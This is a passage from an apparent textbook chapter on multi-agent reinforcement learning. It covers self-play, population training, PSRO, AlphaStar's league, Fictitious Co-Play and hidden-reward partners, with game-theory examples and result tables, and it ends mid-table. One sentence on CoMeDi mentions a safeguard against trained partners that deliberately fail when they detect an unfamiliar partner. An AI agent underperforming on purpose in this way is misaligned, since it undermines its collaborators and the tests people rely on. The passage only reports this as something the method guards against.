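In self-play, the companions' reward changes whenever the learner's does, so the world stays consistent with the reward. A generous learner, for example, never trains among companions that were trained on a selfish learner's reward. Using saved versions of the learner keeps this consistency, because they trained on the same reward, though for less time. But if the designer changes the reward in the middle of a run, the program should discard the versions saved before the change, since they learned from the old reward.

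This consistency does not determine which equilibrium the copies reach. In the stag hunt, suppose again that the learner's reward is its own payoff plus w times the companion's. Hunting stag then earns more only if the copy hunts stag with a probability above 1/(2 + 2w). With w = 0 the threshold is 50%, so a learner that starts out hunting stag 40% of the time will drift towards hare, and one that starts at 60% will drift towards stag. With w = 1 the threshold falls to 25%, so more starting policies lead to the better outcome. But both hunting hare remains an equilibrium for every positive w, because a hunter who switches to stag alone lowers its own payoff without raising the other's.

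Self-play also assumes that the agents the learner will meet share its reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner with w = 0.7 gets 3 when it plays copies of itself and 0 when its companion defects. If the real companions care only about their own payoff, the self-play score is the wrong measure of how well the learner will do with them.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, neither problem is serious. Suppose the learner's equilibrium policy earns it v. The opponent is already playing a best response, which holds the learner's reward as low as possible, so the learner would earn at least v against any other opponent, whatever that opponent's own reward. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. Every equilibrium also gives the learner the same v,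 because its policy from any one of them guarantees that equilibrium's value against all opponents, and the same is true for the other player.

The argument fails when the players share interests, because a companion that departs from the equilibrium may hurt the learner as well as itself. For example, a learner trained to hunt stag gets 0 instead of 4 if its companion hunts hare. The argument also fails when the players' interests are partly opposed. Suppose two players each demand a share of ten coins and get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. Any two demands that add up to exactly ten are an equilibrium. In one training run, the copies might learn that the first mover demands seven and the second demands three, while in another run they learn that both demand five. If the first mover from the first run meets the second mover from the other, they demand twelve coins in total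 and get nothing.

### Pong from competition to cooperation

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an early experiment with changing rewards, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two agents to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball past the other. The agents were separate neural networks that learned at the same time, rather than copies of one network. But both trained on the same reward rule, so changing it affected the learner and its companion together, as in self-play.

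A player always received −1 for missing the ball. The researchers varied the reward ρ for getting the ball past the opponent from +1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which penalises both players equally whenever the ball goes out. For each of nine values of ρ, they trained a pair of players for 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps and then averaged the pair's behaviour over ten games.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
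|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

At the cooperative end, the players sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth, which could keep it in play indefinitely. Only some rallies reached this pattern, so the averages in the last two rows vary widely between games, with standard deviations above 500. Although the designers wanted long rallies, the players also stopped serving once ρ was zero or lower, because a serve could then bring them no positive reward. Instead, they waited about 400 frames for one of the random actions built into the test to restart the game.

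In the team's table, the length of rallies rises more than sixtyfold between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75, although members of the team describe the change from competition to cooperation as smooth in a popular account, Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*. The total size of the rewards also varied with ρ, but that does not by itself explain the jump. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) reran the sweep with rewards rescaled to give an equally strong training signal at each setting, and again found an abrupt increase.

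Their explanation is that an endless rally is best for both players at every negative ρ, but agents that cannot yet sustain one do better by competing for the smaller penalty. At ρ = −0.5, two equally skilled players who compete lose an average of 0.75 each per point, whereas they would lose nothing in an endless rally. The trained pair still averaged only about six hits per rally. A designer who tried only ρ = −0.5 might conclude that the penalty for scoring barely affects cooperation, although a slightly larger penalty greatly increases it.

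The sweep varied the rewards of the learner and its companion together, so it cannot show how much of the change comes from each. Robohub's article lists a match between a competitive and a cooperative agent as a question for later work.

### Conventions that only copies understand

A learner trained with copies of itself can come to rely on arbitrary signals. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its value; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and look alike, and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 with its copy. But a separate training run may settle on any of the nine, so agents from different runs match only one time in nine and average about 0.11. The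 0.9 lever would be a far better choice with a stranger, but self-play never settles on it.

The card game Hanabi allows many more such choices. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and work together to lay out cards of five colours in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited number of hints, each telling a partner which of its cards have a certain colour or number. Copies can therefore do well by giving a hint a second meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play its first card from the left. "Red" would work just as well, and agents from another training run may use it instead.

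Hu and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. They then compared each agent's self-play score, earned with a copy of itself, to its cross-play score, earned with the other agents trained by the same method. The base method was SAD, at the time the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Some agents were also trained on the auxiliary task of predicting whether a card was playable.

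| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the difference of nearly 20 points with other partners. In one mismatched pair of SAD agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". All of these agents were expert players with the same goal, and they differed only in the codes they had learned.

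*Other-play* changes self-play so that such codes stop working during training. At the start of each episode of Hanabi, the program shuffles the colour names separately for each player, so what one calls blue the other may call green. Hu and colleagues call this relabelling a symmetry because it leaves the game's rules and score unchanged. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), which here is the score the two players share when they follow policies π¹ and π². Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ. In the lever game, relabelling can swap any of the nine equal levers for another, so the best choice is the lever worth 0.9.

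Shuffling the colours prevents agents from relying on a code tied to one colour, such as blue, but they can still use codes based on numbers. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained this way tend to hint a card's number to show that it is playable. Some arbitrary codes also survive. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling does not change. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance, which is easy for the colours in a card game but harder for driving etiquette or turns of phrase in a conversation.

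Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. In this small sample, people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in random seed, so its good cross-play score did not reliably indicate how well it would play with people. Self-play agents had a similar problem with human partners in Overcooked, the cooking game from the last section.

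### Copies or fixed opponents

These failures come from games where partners need to understand each other. In competitive games, self-play often prepares an agent better than a fixed opponent does. In a 2017 paper, Tampuu and colleagues compared a competitive Pong agent trained against another learner with one trained against the game's built-in script. The agent trained against another learner improved more slowly at first, since neither player knew how to play, but after 50 rounds it beat the script-trained agent by an average of 21 to 2. It also beat three of four new hand-written opponents and narrowly lost to the strongest. The script-trained agent lost to all four, apparently because it had specialised in exploiting a weakness in the script.

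*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models. A single model plays both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker) and a negotiation over resources. It writes out its reasoning before each move and receives 1, 0 or −1 at the end for a win, draw or loss. The aim is to improve its reasoning in general, so the researchers tested it on mathematics and science questions not seen in training.

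One technical difficulty comes from using the same network on both sides. The player who moves first may win more often, and then a win from that side says less about the quality of its moves. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average b of the results for each game and each side, and train on the difference between the result R and that average:

- b ← αb + (1 − α)R
- A = R − b

With α set to 0.95, b changes slowly. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

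With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, improved its average score on eight benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7%. The gain from the correction depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 23.9% to 25.9%.

Liu and colleagues also trained against three fixed opponents. Against random moves, training collapsed. Against two fixed language models, the learner improved at first and then levelled off, and its reasoning improved less than with self-play. They argue that the learner was exploiting a static opponent, and report that its win rate against one of the models, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model's win rate against its own recent copies stayed between 50% and 52%. These win rates are weak evidence, because a learner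 that was getting better at the games would also win more often against Gemini, and a model will win about half its games against a near-identical copy whether it is improving, stagnating or cycling through the same strategies. The benchmark scores support the case for self-play more directly.

A later rerun makes the size of the gain less certain. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on the same small Qwen model. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the untrained one scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the five-point drop could easily be chance, but the rerun clearly did not reproduce the large improvement. Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning cannot separate reasoning that is useful elsewhere, such as working through cases,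 from tricks that only help in one game. They had another language model grade the reasoning and used the grades to adjust the training signal, which raised the AMC-23 score to 60%.

Li and colleagues expanded SPIRAL's three games into 29 families with hundreds of variants. They first trained the small Qwen model to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, then used self-play. Its average on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play, so self-play contributed 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained. The games may matter less than SPIRAL suggests, since imitation on the original three games reached 60.6%, about the same as the 60.8% from an equal amount of reasoning data without games.

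For a designer interested in social behaviour, SPIRAL's results against an unfamiliar opponent may be more informative than the mathematics. In the negotiation game, the model trained on all three games won 33.2% of its matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash, compared with 15.6% for the untrained model and 46.2% for an instruction-tuned model without the self-play training. Liu and colleagues score even the negotiation as a win for one side and a loss for the other. If a designer added w times the opponent's result to the learner's reward R in such a game, the reward would become (1 − w)R, and for any w below 1 the best policies would stay the same. Self-play on zero-sum games therefore cannot show a designer what a reward for helping others would do, even though it can improve a model's negotiating.

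## Training against a population of agents

A learner trained in self-play plays only with agents that behave like it, so it may do badly with others. *Population training* gives it a set of different agents to play with. These may be agents from separate training runs, older versions of the learner, or agents trained to beat it, and some may still be learning.

*Population-based training* (PBT) is a particular algorithm, despite its similar name to training against a population. It trains many agents at once and periodically replaces a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one, making small random changes to the copy's settings, such as its learning rate. PBT works even on agents that never meet, such as robots that each learn to walk alone, and a learner can train against a hundred frozen partners without any copying. People confuse PBT with training against a population because some systems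 combine them, as Carroll and colleagues did with the three PBT agents in their kitchen experiment.

To build a population, a designer decides which agents belong to it, which play each other and which keep learning. Members can differ in random seed, skill, network design or reward. The program can pair them at random, match agents of similar skill, or pair the learner mostly with opponents that beat it. Freezing the companions turns the learner's task back into a single-agent problem, with a companion drawn at random at the start of each episode. The learner doesn't know which one it has drawn, so it has to work that out from the companion's behaviour and adjust as it plays. If the companions keep learning, they can respond to the learner's reward, as in self-play.

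### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that grows a population one policy at a time. They call it policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where an "oracle" is a policy trained to respond to the others. It works as follows:

1. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random.
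2. The program plays every combination of the players' policies and records the average payoffs in a table.
3. From the table, it computes a *meta-strategy* for each player, which gives a probability to each of that player's policies.
4. For each player, it trains a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from the other players' meta-strategies.
5. It adds the new policies to the population, fills in the missing table entries and goes back to step 3.

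Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with a policy that always plays rock, and the meta-strategy is always an equilibrium of the table so far. The best response to rock is paper, so the first policy added plays paper. The equilibrium of the table with rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next policy plays scissors. The table then contains all three moves, and its equilibrium plays each with probability one third. PSRO reaches these shares exactly after adding two policies, while fictitious self-play took a hundred versions to get within a percentage point of them.

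The rule in step 3 determines the kind of training. PSRO becomes the cycling form of self-play if the meta-strategy puts all its probability on the newest policy, and fictitious play if it gives every saved policy equal probability.

Lanctot and colleagues warn that using the equilibrium outside zero-sum games will make the new policies overfit to one particular equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, if both players start by hunting hare, the best response is to hunt hare, so PSRO stops without ever trying stag. To counter overfitting, Lanctot and colleagues give every policy in the population a minimum probability, but this can't help if none of those policies hunts stag.

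The designer's reward also affects which policies enter the population, so two designers who start from the same random policies but use different rewards can end up with different populations. Suppose the players start by hunting stag half the time, and each player's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other's. With w = 0, hunting stag and hunting hare earn the same reward on average, so PSRO could add either policy next. With any positive w, hunting stag earns more, so PSRO adds that policy.

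Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a neural-network version of fictitious self-play on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. PSRO improved faster at first, but fictitious self-play eventually came closer to equilibrium. PSRO won more from fixed opponents, probably because it had trained to exploit the flaws of weaker policies. In a game of laser tag, a faster variant of PSRO reduced how much reward agents lost when they played with agents from other training runs. The researchers measured this loss with a metric they call joint-policy correlation.

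Filling the table takes a lot of computation because it has Kⁿ entries when each of n players has K policies, and the program has to play many games to estimate each entry. With ten policies each, two players need 100 entries and four players need 10,000. The faster variant doesn't store the table. It fixes the number of policies in advance, trains them all in parallel and updates the meta-strategies from sampled games, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Researchers are still developing PSRO. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train the responses on less data.

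### Capture the Flag and evolving rewards

PSRO keeps the reward fixed while the population grows. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let the rewards change too. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III. Two teams of two each try to take the other's flag and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

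A reward for winning alone arrives once every 4,500 actions, and the self-play agent that trained on it learned nothing. But the game also registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, getting tagged or seeing a teammate score. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each of 30 agents its own internal reward, with a separate weight for each event, and trained the population on two levels:

- On the inner level, each agent uses reinforcement learning to maximise its own internal reward.
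- On the outer level, PBT changes the weights and learning settings to raise the agent's chance of being on the winning team.

Both levels use games among the 30 agents. For each game, the program picks one agent at random and then three others, favouring those with a similar Elo rating, a score based on past results that predicts who will win. At intervals, PBT compares an agent with another in the population. The weaker agent copies the stronger one's policy, internal reward and learning settings, with the threshold for copying set at a win probability of 70%. Most of the copied values then have a 5% chance of going up or down by a fifth. The agent plays 1,000 games before PBT can change it again.

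Changing a weight by a fifth can't turn a reward into a penalty, so each weight keeps the sign the researchers gave it. Every agent started with a positive weight for a teammate's capture, for example, so the experiment could show how much an agent should value its teammate's success, but not whether to value it at all.

Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled, and the agents defended their base more. Each change to one agent's reward also changed the population that the other 29 trained with. PBT scored each reward among agents whose own rewards and policies were changing, so it never compared two rewards in an unchanged population.

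Because PBT copies the agents that do best, it can also make the whole population worse off. Suppose it selects for material payoff in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, and the population mixes agents with w = 0, which defect, and agents with w = 0.7, which cooperate. If a share q of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 3q and a defector averages 1 + 4q, which is always more. PBT will tend to copy the defectors until everyone defects and gets 1, even though a population of cooperators would get 3 each. Capture the Flag avoids this problem within a team because teammates win or lose together, but a designer who wants agents to be considerate towards rivals would need a different measure on the outer level.

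The researchers also trained simpler versions of their agent to see what each part contributed. One test was "fetch", a version of Capture the Flag in which two copies of the same agent play without opponents.

| Training method | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as reward | 9 |
| Population with PBT, standard points | 14 |
| Population with PBT, evolved rewards | 23 |
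| The same, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

None of these agents had trained on fetch, and the scripted bots that come with the game scored 14. The rise from 14 to 23 suggests that evolving the rewards helped. The rise from 9 to 14 is harder to interpret, because training in a population gave the agents both more varied companions and the benefits of PBT's copying and tuning. The test paired each agent with its own copy, so it doesn't measure how well the agents cooperate with strangers.

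The tournaments with 40 human players test that more directly. Pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people, and the only people who beat a pair of agents in these tournaments had an agent as their teammate. In a separate study, two professional games testers who could talk to each other learned to beat a pair of agents consistently on one fixed map by working out the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents also reacted faster and aimed better than people. When the researchers reduced the agents' aim to human accuracy, the agents' win rate dropped but stayed above the human one. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population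 diverse as one of the method's limitations.

### AlphaStar's league

One way to keep a population diverse is to give its members different jobs. DeepMind did this for AlphaStar, its agent for StarCraft II. According to the announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), no AI before AlphaStar had reached the top league of a major esport in the unrestricted game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain how it trained in a "league" of three kinds of agent:

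- *Main agents* are the ones the researchers want to make strong. They play the current main agents and the league's past players, and meet those that beat them most often.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- *League exploiters* play against all past players and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

All the agents start by imitating human games. As they train, they occasionally add frozen copies of themselves to the league, after which the exploiters can restart from the imitation policy. An exploiter can be useful even if it has only one trick that beats a main agent, because the main agent will keep meeting that trick until it learns to stop it.

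The league had 12 learning agents: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three races. Over 44 days they produced almost 900 players. Each learning agent used 32 of Google's AI chips, for a total equivalent to about 46 years on a single chip. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official servers. They played anonymously, so the ranking doesn't show how AlphaStar would do against people who could study it over repeated matches.

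Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setup with one map and one race. The main agents reached an Elo rating of 1540 when trained without exploiters, 1693 with main exploiters added, and 1824 with league exploiters added as well. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 1824 should beat one rated 1540 about 84% of the time. Agents trained by self-play alone reached 1519, almost as high as with the main agents' usual mixture of current and past opponents, but they forgot more. Their win rate against whichever past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that included past opponents.

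The league depended on human play for much of its variety. In the same small setup, agents trained without human data reached a rating of only 149. Because the league's agents started by imitating humans and stayed close to human play, they kept trying strategies they would have been unlikely to find by chance.

An exploiter could be useful in a social simulation too, but training may not remove the weakness it finds. Suppose an exploiter in the prisoner's dilemma maximises its own payoff against a learner with w = 0.7. The exploiter learns to defect, which gives it a payoff of 5 and the learner 0. The learner's reward is 3.5 for cooperating with a defector and only 1.7 for defecting, so it will go on cooperating however often they play. The exploiter has revealed a flaw in the reward, which the designer has to fix. This problem doesn't arise in StarCraft, because a main agent loses reward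 whenever an exploiter beats it.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Exploiters are less useful when the aim is to cooperate with people, who usually want the learner to succeed. What the learner needs then is practice with partners who do things differently. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a simple way to provide this in a version of the Overcooked kitchens:

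1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Save each agent at the start of training, at the point where it earns half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze all 96 and train the learner with partners drawn at random from the set.

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains a simulated cook with partners that no longer learn, which are versions of other agents saved at different points in their training. Agents trained from different random seeds may settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The saved versions range from beginners to experts, and saving them requires no extra training. Since the partners can't learn the cook's habits, the cook has to adapt to theirs.

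Strouse and colleagues compared the FCP agent with one trained by self-play, one trained with a clone of human players, and one trained in a population of 32 agents that all learned together. Those 32 agents came to play alike because they shared a reward and each earned more by fitting in with the others. FCP used the same number of agents but trained them separately, which kept their conventions different.

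The researchers also tried FCP without the saved beginner and intermediate versions, and with partners whose networks varied in size and memory. The scores are the average number of soups the two players delivered together.

| Test partner | FCP | FCP without earlier versions | FCP with varied networks | Varied networks, without earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
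| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Training with partners of different skill mattered most. With an untrained partner, an agent trained only with experts delivered about one soup, while one trained with the full method delivered more than eight. Training with the earlier versions also helped when the partner was skilled.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison), and people preferred it as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used both about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. Some participants noticed that certain partners moved around them, while others stayed stuck until the person got out of the way.

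These results partly answer a question left open by Carroll and colleagues, whose agent did better after training with a human clone than with a PBT population of three. When the population was larger and its members were trained separately, training with varied partners worked better than training with a humanlike one. But Strouse and colleagues used just one clone as a training partner, and trained it on only half of five recorded games per kitchen. They mention other work in which training with several clones made agents more robust, so a better set of clones might narrow the gap.

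### Companions that set the tasks

In all of these designs, the learner's companions play a game that someone else wrote, whereas in *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) they write the problems. *PopuLoRA* builds on a method in which one language model acts as both teacher and student. The model proposes programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and its reward comes from a program that checks the answers. For a valid puzzle, the teacher's reward is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of the student's attempts that succeed, or zero if none succeed. This should favour puzzles that are hard but possible.

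When a single model both wrote the puzzles as teacher and solved them as student, it settled into easy ones, and its success rate rose to near perfect. By the hundredth training step, it was writing programs as trivial as one that multiplies a number by three. Creus Castanyer and colleagues then trained four teachers and four students as separate *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to one frozen model. They matched each teacher with a student of similar strength, and every ten steps they replaced the weakest quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the strongest. The students' success rates fell when teachers found harder puzzles and rose as the students caught up, and the puzzles grew longer and more complex.

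The population did better than the single model on tests that neither had trained on. Its members averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and 38.2% across seven mathematics benchmarks, while the single model scored 17.3% and 34.1%. But a population may not be necessary to prevent the collapse. Two separate models, one teacher and one student, also avoided it and beat the single model on most benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the roles matters most. In social simulations where copies of an assistant both set a task and carry it out, an easy first step would therefore be to train separate agents for the two jobs.

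The adapters also make a population of language models much faster to train. Training all eight took 1.31 times as long as training the single model on the same machine, because the adapters shared most of the computation, even though the total number of training examples grew with the number of adapters.

The environment can matter as much as the opponent. An opponent that charges straight at the learner is dangerous in an open field, while a defensive one may be harder to beat in a maze. In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan and colleagues choose the environment and opponent together, based on the learner's *regret*, the gap between the reward it earned and the most it could have earned in that environment against that opponent. They illustrate this with three opponents and four environments.

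| Companion | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Companion C and environment 3 have the highest average regret, but pairing them gives a regret of only 0.4. The learner has the most to gain from companion A in environment 1, where regret is 0.6, but a program that selected by averages alone would not choose that pair.

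MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the learner as co-players and stores a list of difficult environments for each. It usually picks the co-player whose list contains the environment with the highest regret, but every other co-player has some chance of being picked. It then either trains the learner on an environment from that list or tests a new one to see whether to add it. In laser tag and car racing, both competitive two-player games, agents trained this way did better on unfamiliar levels with unfamiliar opponents than agents from the other methods tested.

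Choosing levels by regret means that the reward also affects which levels the learner trains on, because regret depends on that reward. If one learner receives a bonus for helping others and another doesn't, they will train on different levels as well as against different copies of themselves. A designer can compare the two rewards fairly by training both learners on the same recorded list of companions and environments.

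### What happens to a population when the reward changes

A population is only independent of the learner's reward if the designer keeps it that way, and most of these designs don't.

| Design | The learner's companions | Do they keep learning? | If the designer changes the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | Policies from earlier rounds | No, but each round adds new ones | Later rounds add different policies |
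| Capture the Flag | 29 other agents | Yes | All the agents adapt, and their internal rewards evolve |
| AlphaStar | Current agents and frozen past players | Some do | New players reflect the new reward, but old ones don't |
| FCP | 96 frozen partners | No | The partners stay the same until the designer retrains them |

FCP can break the circular dependence between the reward and the partners, as a single frozen companion can, and its larger set of partners makes the result less likely to depend on one partner's quirks. But to see how the partners would have responded to a new reward, the designer has to train 32 new agents on it, which makes the population depend on the reward again.

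The stag hunt shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a designer trains many pairs of copies by self-play, with starting policies spread evenly from never hunting stag to always hunting it. With w = 0, copies that start above 50% end up hunting stag, so half the population does. With w = 1, the threshold is 25%, so three quarters do. The designer then freezes each population and trains a new learner in it on the same reward. With w = 0, the learner gets a payoff of 2 whether or not it hunts stag. With w = 1, it hunts stag and gets 3. A learner with w = 1 would also hunt stag in the w = 0 population but would get only 2, so the entire improvement comes from the change in its companions.

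A larger population isn't necessarily more varied. If the designer trains 32 agents by self-play in the one-round prisoner's dilemma with w = 0, all 32 defect, and a learner gains no more from training with all of them than with one. In a richer game the agents will differ, but perhaps only in ways that don't matter to the people the learner will meet.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes more steps, so every well-trained partner in an FCP population makes onion soup, though each may take a different route around the kitchen. When a person who dislikes onions gathers only tomatoes, the FCP agent doesn't recognise the plan and spoils the soup. Strouse and colleagues anticipated this kind of failure, saying that FCP needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor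 partners if people have other aims.

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), searches for differences more deliberately by training each new partner to score well with its own copy but badly with the partners already in the set. It also adds a safeguard against partners that fail on purpose when they detect an unfamiliar partner. In an Overcooked user study, CoMeDi was the only agent tested whose average score with people beat the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead trains a generative model on a simulated population so that the model can produce new partners, and adjusts the model with a small amount of human data.

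CoMeDi scores every partner with the same reward, so it is better at finding partners that make onion soup in new ways than partners that prefer to make tomato soup. A designer who needs partners with other goals has to get them from human data or train some partners on different rewards.

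## Giving the other agents different rewards

A designer can produce companions with different goals by drawing their rewards at random. The usual way is to list the things an agent might care about, such as finishing a task, avoiding a collision or seeing another agent do well, and give each one a weight. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on measure these things at each step, a companion's reward is:

- r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ⋯

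The designer chooses a probability distribution over the reward weights, draws a set of weights for each companion and trains the companion on the resulting reward. The learner then has to handle companions with many different motives, instead of only ones that share its own.

The terms on the list limit what a companion can want, and the range of the weights determines how common each kind of companion is. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, a companion always defects if the weight w it gives the learner's payoff is below 1/4, and always cooperates if w is above 2/3. If the designer draws w evenly from 0 to 1, a quarter of the companions always defect and a third always cooperate. If the range goes up to 2, two thirds always cooperate. Extending the range further increases the share of cooperators but adds no new kind of companion.

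The designer also decides whether the learner can see its companion's reward weights. A learner that sees them can find the best response to each kind of companion, but it won't have them when it meets a person. If the weights are hidden, the learner has to infer what its companion wants from the companion's behaviour, or settle for a policy that does tolerably well with everyone.

Drawing rewards this way also makes the companions depend less on the learner's reward. In self-play, changing the learner's reward also changes the companions' rewards, but here their rewards stay the same, even if they keep learning.

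### A stag hunt with two kinds of hunter

A hypothetical stag hunt shows what a learner gains by recognising its companion's motive. The reward for hunting stag is still 4 with a partner and 0 alone, but the reward for hunting hare is now 3 instead of 2. Some companions receive a bonus of 4 for hunting stag, and the rest receive a bonus of 2 for hunting hare. These bonuses are large enough that each companion hunts the animal it gets a bonus for, whatever the learner does.

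If a share q of the companions hunts stag, the learner averages 4q from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is worth hunting only if q is above 75%. Suppose the learner trains where 90% hunt stag. It learns to hunt stag and averages 3.6. If the designer then deploys it where only 60% hunt stag, the same policy averages 2.4, less than the 3 it would get from hare. A learner that can recognise each companion's type hunts stag with the 60% and hare with the other 40%, and averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

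When the two types look alike, the learner needs time to find out which it has met. Over ten rounds with the same companion, it could hunt hare in the first round, see what the companion does and match it from then on. Among the 60%, this gives an average of (3 + 9 × 3.6)/10 = 3.54, so the learner keeps most of the benefit.

The training mix affects whether the learner acquires this skill. Immediately recognising which companions hunt stag raises the average reward from 3 to 3.75 when 75% of them do, but only from 3.6 to 3.9 when 90% do. A designer who wants the learner to pay attention to motives may therefore need to include more of the rare types in training than it will meet in practice.

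### Cooks with hidden preferences

The person who dislikes onions, and whose tomato soup the Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agent spoiled, comes from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. The paper's solution, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), treats such preferences as rewards that the learner can't see:

1. Draw random weights for events in the kitchen, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup.
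2. Train a partner on the reward those weights define, together with a teammate that trains on the game's own reward. Only the partner knows its weights.
3. Repeat this for many sets of weights, and keep the partners that differ most in how often they trigger each event.
4. Freeze these partners, add an equal number of varied partners trained on the game's reward, and train the learner with partners drawn from this pool of 36.

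The selection in step 3 matters because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. When the researchers kept every partner, the pool grew to 54, but the learner did worse in two of the three kitchens where they tried this.

They then tested the learner with hand-written partners that had strong habits and were not in the training pool. The table gives the average score for four of the ten pairings.

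| What the partner does | Kitchen | FCP | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts tomatoes in the pot | Distant Tomato | 15.6 | 277.9 |
| Puts tomatoes in the pot and delivers soup | Distant Tomato | 177.9 | 234.6 |
| Leaves dishes on the counters | Counter Circuit | 57.0 | 78.5 |
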